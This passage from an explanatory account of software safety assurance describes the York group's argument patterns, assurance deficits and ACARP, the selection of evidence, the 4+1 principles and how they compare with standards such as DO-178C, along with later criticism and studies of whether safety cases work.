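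In the brake controller example, the software must send the command within 50 milliseconds. At the next tier, the architecture, the designers divide the work between a reader, which puts the pedal's position in shared memory, and the controller, which takes it from there and commands the brakes. Each part now needs a derived software safety requirement. The reader must record any pedal movement within 20 milliseconds, and the controller must act on any change in the memory within 30. Together these capture the original requirement, because 20 and 30 add up to 50.

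The architecture also creates a new danger. If the reader stops, the controller will keep sending commands on time but base them on an old pedal position. Analysts can find this by applying the five failure categories to the flow between the two components. The designers then add a requirement that the controller reject any reading more than 20 milliseconds old and use a second sensor.

Weaver's pattern would already have led the developer to look for an old reading. But the 2009 patterns make the search for new dangers a separate claim at every tier, so a gap in that search is easier to see. Developers may omit the claim at some tiers or replace it with an assumption, but Hawkins and Kelly warn that an assumption greatly reduces assurance and that the developer may need to justify the choice.

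The developer must also show that the designers have not introduced hazardous errors. The pattern requires supporting evidence about the design, the process that produced it, or both. A developer could therefore rely on process evidence alone here, which would bring back the inductive gap that Habli and colleagues criticised.

### Six steps and their guide words

The patterns provide an outline, but the developer still has to write particular claims and choose evidence. Kelly had earlier divided the construction of a GSN argument into six steps:

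1. Identify the goals to support.
2. Define the basis on which those goals are stated, such as the system and its operating conditions.
3. Choose a strategy for supporting the goals.
4. Define the basis for the strategy, including its assumptions.
5. Elaborate the strategy into new goals, and return to step 1 for each of them.
6. When a goal needs no further breakdown, identify the evidence that supports it.

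Developers can lose information at every step, because each decision about wording, assumptions or evidence also determines what the argument leaves out. Hawkins and Kelly call the resulting uncertainty an assurance deficit. To find these deficits systematically, they applied HAZOP to the argument, using guide words to consider how each of the six steps could go wrong, as Pumfrey had done for flows of data.

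For the claim that the controller acts within 30 milliseconds, the developer uses the guide word "less" at step 2 to ask whether the stated conditions cover less than real use. They might describe normal running but leave out a restart after a power interruption, in which case nobody knows how quickly the brakes would respond if the computer restarted during a landing. At step 6, the developer uses "other than" to ask whether the evidence concerns something other than the delivered system. The engineers might have measured the timing on a development computer whose processor differs from the aircraft's.

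Both deficits are gaps in what the developer knows. They don't show that the controller is too slow, but filling them might reveal that the claim is false. Menon and colleagues therefore treat deficits as places to look for counter-evidence, which is evidence that undermines the argument. For example, if another project found a dangerous restart delay, that would suggest how much this gap matters.

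### Which deficits are acceptable

Nobody can know everything about a program, so some deficits will remain. Menon and colleagues judge each one in two stages. They first ask how important the affected claim is to the whole safety argument, and then how much the missing information could change confidence in that claim. The combined impact puts the deficit in one of three categories:

| Category | Impact on the safety argument | What the developer must do |
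|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Too high to justify under any circumstances | Reduce it |
| Potentially tolerable | Between the two extremes | Reduce it, unless the cost is out of proportion to the impact |
| Broadly acceptable | Negligible | Nothing more |

They modelled this on ALARP, the British principle that operators should make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and called their version ACARP, "as confident as reasonably practicable". ACARP differs from ALARP in that the money spent buys information rather than reducing the risk.

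If the developers cannot justify a deficit, the project enters a "containment" phase. Managers can then add further analysis, repeat earlier work, or look for protection elsewhere in the system, such as an independent emergency brake. If none of this works, they consider changing how or where people will use the software. Safety experts advise on the evidence, but managers make the final decision, and the project must record which managers made it.

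### Which evidence is enough

Deficits often come from the evidence. In *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence* (2010), Hawkins and Kelly therefore ask developers to consider whether the type of evidence can support the claim, whether the particular item can support it, and whether people can trust that item.

The table summarises their answers to the question about types, for a claim that the software will always produce a required output.

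| Type | What it can contribute | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Shows that each test case gives the required output | The cases may not trigger every possible output |
| Analysis | Shows that the inputs will always give the expected output | Depends on an accurate model and correct assumptions about the hardware |
| Review | Checks for mistakes in the design or code | Subjective, and cannot directly show that the software meets the requirement |
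| Field experience | Reveals errors that occurred in use | May not have exposed every error, and the new setting may differ |

Combining types of evidence helps only if one type makes up for a limit of another. For the brake controller, analysis could cover timing paths that the tests never triggered, and tests on the real processor could check the assumptions behind the analysis.

An item of evidence can still be inadequate if it concerns the wrong version, covers too little or examines the wrong level of detail. Hawkins and Kelly judge whether it can be trusted by applying guide words again, this time to the process that produced it. For a set of test results, "less" could mean that the testers were not competent enough, and "as well as" could mean that the developers also tested their own work. "Other than" could mean that test cases had the wrong expected result, so the software passes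 without doing what it should.

If the answer to any question is no, the developer needs other evidence or a different argument. The developer can also weaken the claim, but the weaker claim may no longer support the claims above it. If the answer is unclear, the developer can add backing, such as an explanation of why the development computer's timings represent those on the aircraft's processor. Finally, the developer writes down why the evidence is sufficient.

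### How much still rests on judgement

Two engineers should agree on some of these questions, such as whether the tests used the delivered code or whether the timing analysis included a restart, because anyone can check the answers. They should also agree that a few successful tests cannot show that a late command is impossible.

They may well disagree about what to do next. One engineer might call the missing restart analysis broadly acceptable because computers rarely restart during a landing, and another might call it intolerable because the consequences could be fatal. Menon and colleagues give no thresholds between the categories. They say the same deficit can be negligible in one system and intolerable in another, so no general table could settle the matter. A formal comparison of costs and benefits is possible in theory, but they expect a qualitative one to be more useful in many cases.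 They advise people who cannot form a judgement to seek expert help.

Comparing cost with confidence is also harder than comparing cost with risk. Engineers can express a reduction in risk as fewer expected deaths, but confidence has no such unit. They also cannot know in advance what the information they pay for will show, since the restart analysis might increase confidence or might reveal a two-second delay.

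Arguments about trust have no natural end either. If the developer supports a test result with an argument about the testers, that argument needs evidence, such as an audit, and someone could then ask for an argument about the auditors. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues moved these arguments about trust into a separate confidence argument in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011). This makes the safety argument clearer, but people must still decide when to stop asking for further support.

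The York researchers did not claim to have removed subjectivity. In 2005 Weaver and colleagues defined assurance as a qualitative statement of confidence, because they thought safety arguments were too large and too subjective to measure easily. Habli and colleagues thought that stating the subjective steps openly would make them easier to justify. The method does help with this, because the two engineers know that they disagree about restarts. They might never have discussed the subject if they had relied on a certificate of compliance with a SIL.

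That benefit depends on someone being willing to look for problems. The developers who identify the deficits usually want the regulator to accept their system, and they can use guide words without considering answers that would weaken their case. Menon and colleagues require evidence of a search for counter-evidence, but Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, still lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice. An independent assessor can challenge the developers, although neither Menon and colleagues nor Hawkins and Kelly tested whether separate assessors would put the same deficit in the same category.

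## 2011 to 2026: trials, common principles and criticism

*Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, 2011) reports on the York group's two attempts to use its argument patterns on real systems, and sets four criteria for success. The patterns should be easy for development teams to understand and apply, and they should suit any safety-critical software. The finished argument should concentrate on how the software contributes to hazards, and a reviewer should be able to judge easily whether the argument is sufficient.

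### A driverless vehicle and an avionics unit

The first system was the Wildcat, an all-terrain vehicle that BAE Systems had adapted to drive itself. It followed an off-road route by GPS and steered around stationary objects. When it lost the GPS signal, it estimated its position using an inertial measurement unit, which senses the vehicle's motion. The errors in this estimate grow with time, so in a long tunnel the vehicle might hit a known object that its planned path avoided.

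The researchers wrote only the part of the argument covering collisions after a loss of GPS, and stopped where evidence would normally come in. They started from a requirement that the vehicle keep to its last good path until the signal returned. But to use the patterns, a developer must say how the software contributes to a hazard, and this requirement mentioned neither the hazard nor the software. After some confusion, the researchers restated it as a failure of the software to plan a safe path when the vehicle has no GPS signal.

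They could then write requirements for the software. During a momentary loss, the software should navigate by the inertial unit, and after 30 seconds it should stop the vehicle. They noted that stopping is also risky, because a stranded military vehicle could fall into enemy hands.

The second system was a safety-critical avionics unit early in development. Its software had a Controller, which performed the unit's functions, and a Safety Monitor, which checked every critical output and blocked any that would violate a set of safety properties. The engineers had written these properties in Z, a mathematical specification language.

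The planned system tests would compare the software's behaviour directly with the safety properties, but the unit tests would compare each small piece of code only with its own design specification. If a designer had misstated a safety property in that specification, the code could pass its tests and still be unsafe. The static analysis had a similar weakness because it checked the code against annotations that somebody had to derive from the properties. The researchers concluded that the developers should restate the safety properties at every level of design. They also found that the developers had searched for new kinds of failure only in the architecture, and not very systematically.

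The avionics team said that working through the argument had shown them how much of their attention went to general assurance activities rather than to activities addressing specific contributions to hazards. Their comment bears on the dispute about process standards.

Hawkins and colleagues were confident that the patterns met all four criteria. The evidence is good for the third, since both exercises turned attention to what the software could do wrong. It is weaker for ease of use. The people who applied the patterns to the Wildcat were new to them and managed fairly easily, but they were researchers working on a small part of an argument, not a development team with a whole system. Hawkins and colleagues also did not report that an independent assessor had judged either argument, which would have been the natural test of the fourth criterion.

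Hawkins, Kelly and two York colleagues also thought that, without the patterns, the avionics team might have found the gaps only later and at greater cost. This is a guess, because no second team worked without the patterns. Hawkins and Kelly were evaluating their own catalogue, but the group did acknowledge that users needed clearer instructions, particularly for large and complex safety cases.

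### Two routes for the same brakes

In 2013 Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid published a comparison of safety arguments and prescriptive certification in the journal *Safety Science*. They described how a developer could construct a safety argument for the software of an aircraft wheel-braking system, and how the developer could gain assurance in the same software by following prescriptive guidelines.

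They concluded that a successful certification system can use both prescriptive guidelines and safety arguments. The guidelines can produce much of the evidence, and an argument can explain why that evidence supports the safety claims, even when a developer is following a prescriptive standard. They thereby conceded a good deal to the standards that the York group had spent a decade criticising. But they compared the two approaches only on paper, without developing the braking software each way, so the comparison cannot show which approach leads to fewer dangerous failures.

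### The 4+1 principles

If standards and arguments can work together, they presumably have something in common. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, also from 2013, tried to say what it is. They proposed four principles for any safety-related software and a further one that applies to all the others, which they numbered "4+1":

- Principle 1: developers define software safety requirements that address the software's contribution to system hazards.
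- Principle 2: developers maintain the intent of those requirements as they break them down into more detailed ones.
- Principle 3: the software satisfies its safety requirements.
- Principle 4: developers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software.
- Principle 4+1: the confidence that developers establish in the other four is in proportion to the software's contribution to risk.

Hawkins and colleagues illustrated the first four principles with failures. For Principle 1 they used "key bounce" in infusion pumps, which deliver drugs. The software reads one press of a key as several, so a nurse who enters 10 millilitres an hour may set the pump to 100. For Principle 2 they used the Warsaw accident, where the detailed braking rules no longer served the purpose of the original requirement. For Principle 3 they used the Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed because its software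 shut down the engines too early. Its engineers had not adequately tested how the software would react to brief false signals from the touchdown sensors.

Principle 4 is less obvious, and an incident on a Boeing 777 near Perth in 2005 shows why it is separate. One of the aircraft's accelerometers had failed about four years earlier, and the software had rightly stopped using it, but the designers had not made the software keep a record of the fault after a restart. When the backup accelerometer also failed, the software started using the first one again. The crew received false warnings, the autopilot behaved dangerously, and the pilot had to disengage it to return safely. Someone could have foreseen this only by asking what new dangers the design itself created.

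Principle 4 also covers simple mistakes in development. During the first Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 soldiers, in part because the software lost precision when converting numbers between formats.

For the last principle, Hawkins and colleagues compared two systems. The Boeing 777's primary flight computers needed the highest level of assurance because their failure could leave nobody in control of the aircraft. The software in the computerised system that protects the reactor at the Sizewell B nuclear power station needed less, because that system has an independent hard-wired backup.

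### Do the standards share them?

Hawkins and colleagues called the principles the "immutable core" of any software safety justification. They were more careful about existing standards, claiming that most contain the principles, though often only implicitly. They checked DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, which covers road vehicles.

| Principle | Common ground | Gap or difference |
|---|---|---|
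| 1. Requirements address hazards | All three connect software requirements with system hazards | DO-178C does this best alongside a companion standard, ARP 4754 |
| 2. Intent survives | All three require traceability | They put little emphasis on intent |
| 3. Software meets requirements | All three cover this well | They recommend different methods |
| 4. Hazardous behaviour | All three require evidence that development introduced no errors | None explicitly requires hazard analysis of the software during development |
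| 4+1. Confidence fits risk | All three ask for more when more is at stake | They measure criticality in different ways |

The three standards agree fully on Principle 3, which nobody in the debate had disputed. On Principles 2 and 4, they agree only on the easier half. A developer who traces every detailed braking rule to a higher requirement meets the usual traceability requirement, but may still have the rules that failed at Warsaw. A developer can also show that the code matches its design without examining what happens when a computer loses its record that an accelerometer has failed.

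A year earlier, Hawkins and Kelly (2012), in *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance*, had published a similar list of principles and said that it came largely from their own previous work. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases*, later showed how each principle corresponds to a part of York's argument pattern. The principles may still describe what good standards have in common, but the York group already had its own framework when it read the standards. The people who wrote those standards might have identified different common principles.

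A developer who has followed DO-178C can go through the principles one at a time, see which ones the existing evidence supports, and do extra work on the rest. Hawkins and colleagues were clear that this does not excuse anyone from complying with the standard.

### How much evidence is enough

Few engineers would object to a principle that software should satisfy its safety requirements, but they disagree about how anyone can know that it does. In *Reducing Our Ignorance* (2011), Holloway and Johnson asked how much confidence people should have in a system because it complies with a given standard. They thought that for any standard, one could probably find a respected expert who would answer "None at all" and another who would answer "Beyond a reasonable doubt". They did not conduct a survey, so this is the impression of two well-placed observers.

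Both of these experts could accept all the York principles, including that confidence should be in proportion to risk, and still disagree about whether, say, the testing that DO-178C requires provides enough confidence. The principles therefore narrow the lack of consensus that McDermid and Pumfrey described in 2001, but leave its hardest part unresolved. Hawkins and colleagues said much the same when they described the management of confidence as still a subject of "significant investigation and debate".

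Hawkins and Kelly's 2012 framework was an attempt to be more definite. They wrote it for large defence projects that combine software from many suppliers. On such projects the company that assembles the system often had to do expensive extra safety work, because suppliers had provided too little evidence or did not understand how their software could endanger the whole platform. The framework has four levels of criticality, which depend on how severe the outcome could be and how much the software contributes to it. For the claim that software meets its safety requirements, the levels work like this:

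| Criticality | Confidence that the supplier must provide |
|---|---|
| Critical | Absolute assurance, with no uncertainty |
| High | All reasonably practicable steps taken; remaining doubt is unlikely to lead to a violation |
| Medium | Remaining doubt would lead to a violation only in exceptional circumstances |
| Low | Remaining doubt could lead to a violation, but not one expected in normal operation |

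The top level is hard to reconcile with York's view that most software safety arguments are inductive, because inductive arguments always leave some uncertainty. At the lower levels, assessors can still disagree about what is "unlikely" or "exceptional".

The four levels also look rather like SILs, but they set how much confidence a supplier must provide and let the supplier choose the techniques. The framework still needs guidance on when an item of evidence is trustworthy, and Hawkins and Kelly based this on best practice in existing standards, including IEC 61508 and DO-178B. To decide how much is enough, they therefore had to borrow from standards whose answers to that question McDermid had doubted.

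The same difficulty appears in UK Defence Standard 00-055, which covers software. According to Osborne's York doctoral thesis, *Identifying Effective Improvements to Software Safety Practice* (2024), contractors must meet five principles and a set of detailed clauses. They must also agree with the Ministry of Defence on another standard to follow, then make up for whatever that standard lacks for military use. Osborne considers the principles laudable but finds it unclear how the other work shows that a contractor has met them.

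### Evidence that safety cases work

Holloway and Johnson wanted researchers to study how well existing methods had worked, and committees to write standards only once credible evidence supported them. York's own methods lacked such evidence too, as three York researchers said a decade later. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) warned that the people who promote safety cases risked a "crisis of legitimacy".

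They found very little research on whether the money that companies spend on safety cases would do more good elsewhere. The main study, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. They considered reports of large projects that had used safety cases successfully to be little more than detailed anecdotes. They had also seen very few reports of anyone reusing argument patterns, especially between organisations, although reuse is the purpose of a catalogue like York's.

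Habli and colleagues did not conclude that safety cases fail. Almost no safety method has good evidence behind it, because accidents are rare and companies will not develop the same system twice for an experiment. But critics have offered a credible alternative, which is to spend the effort on very detailed standards for each kind of product. The useful question is therefore whether and when safety cases work better than such standards.

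To make the question answerable, Habli and colleagues wanted researchers to spell out how a safety case is supposed to change what engineers do. They sketched a study of airborne software that would compare a safety case in GSN with a detailed hazard log and with the usual DO-178C documents. Researchers would count safety events caused by software over five years of operation. They would also use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether the engineers had come to better understand how their software could contribute to hazards. This second measure could give results even if there were no accidents to count.

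Habli and colleagues considered two hypotheses plausible: that a clearer and more rigorous argument would make very little difference for conventional wheel-braking software in a piloted aircraft, and that it would reduce safety events for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft autonomously. The first is striking because wheel-braking software was the example Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid had used in 2013 to show what an argument can do. If both hypotheses are right, the York approach is most valuable for new kinds of system, where engineers have little experience to build into a standard. Habli and colleagues doubted that industry would pay for such a study, and suggested careful observation of single projects as a more realistic start.

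York researchers have extended the approach to newer areas, including machine learning. In 2019, Picardi, Hawkins and two others published a pattern, or reusable argument structure, for making the case that machine learning in medical diagnosis systems is safe enough. Habli and colleagues list it among the recent work that applied existing concepts without giving the field a new theory, so the doubts about evidence apply to it too.

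Osborne examined software safety work in general, not just safety cases. He found studies of accidents in which software played a part, but no empirical study of whether software safety practice is effective. He also thought decades of proposed improvements had achieved little, though he based this partly on anecdotal evidence.

His explanation is that people propose remedies before they know what is wrong. He distinguishes between the practice an organisation wants, the practice its procedures require, and what its engineers actually do. For example, engineers may start writing software safety requirements before the requirements for the component containing the software are finished. An auditor would see a departure from the procedure, but could not tell by comparing the work with the procedure alone whether it was a harmful shortcut or a sensible way to keep the design moving.

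This is awkward for York's methods as well as the standards. Better patterns and guide words will help engineers who want to make a good argument but do not know how. They will help much less when engineers know how but have no time, or when their managers want only a document to hand over.

### Looking for objections from the start

The best-known example of a bad safety case is the one for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, one of which was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He believed that the aircraft would have survived if the safety case had been prepared with proper skill, care and attention. Hawkins takes this as support for the view that safety cases are crucial when used well. However, this is one reviewer's judgement about one accident, and is better evidence that a safety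 case can be worthless than that a good one prevents accidents.

Hawkins draws on the Nimrod review and the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher and prominent critic of safety cases, to explain what goes wrong with them. Developers start by assuming that the system is safe and look for evidence that supports this assumption. Many write the argument after the design is finished, which leaves no chance to improve the system and adds to the pressure to call it safe. The safety case then becomes a document produced only because it is required, and nobody uses it.

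Hawkins does not think that new notations or software tools will cure this. He keeps Kelly's six steps for building an argument but makes developers pause after each level of it to look for reasons why it might be wrong. They can respond to a challenge in several ways:

- Show that the challenge is mistaken.
- Change the system or the argument.
- Add an argument for having confidence in the doubtful point.
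- Add an argument about how people will operate the system.
- Monitor the system in use for signs that the challenge is correct.

They go on to the next level only after that. Independent reviewers examine the case at suitable points, and the operators keep checking it while the system is in use.

His example is an insulin pump. The developers start with three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. When they look for challenges, they find that the materials in earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, so they add a fourth hazard and a claim about it. They also ask whether patients might use the pump in ways the user's guide does not allow for. Design documents cannot answer that question, so they plan an argument based on training records and audits, some of which will not exist until the pumps are in use.

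In another challenge, the developers ask whether a user might modify the pump. They reject the idea because they do not believe it is possible and their tests show the pump to be tamper-proof. They may be right, but they both raised and dismissed the objection themselves. Hawkins relies on the independent reviewers to catch objections that were wrongly dismissed, so the method still depends on having reviewers with the knowledge and authority to disagree.

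The example covers only the upper part of the argument and does not reach the pump's software. Hawkins and his co-authors had written in 2021 that such an illustration helps to explain a method but has no external validity, meaning it cannot show that the method works elsewhere. Hawkins intends to apply the method to more complex systems and to have independent safety case developers assess whether they can use it.
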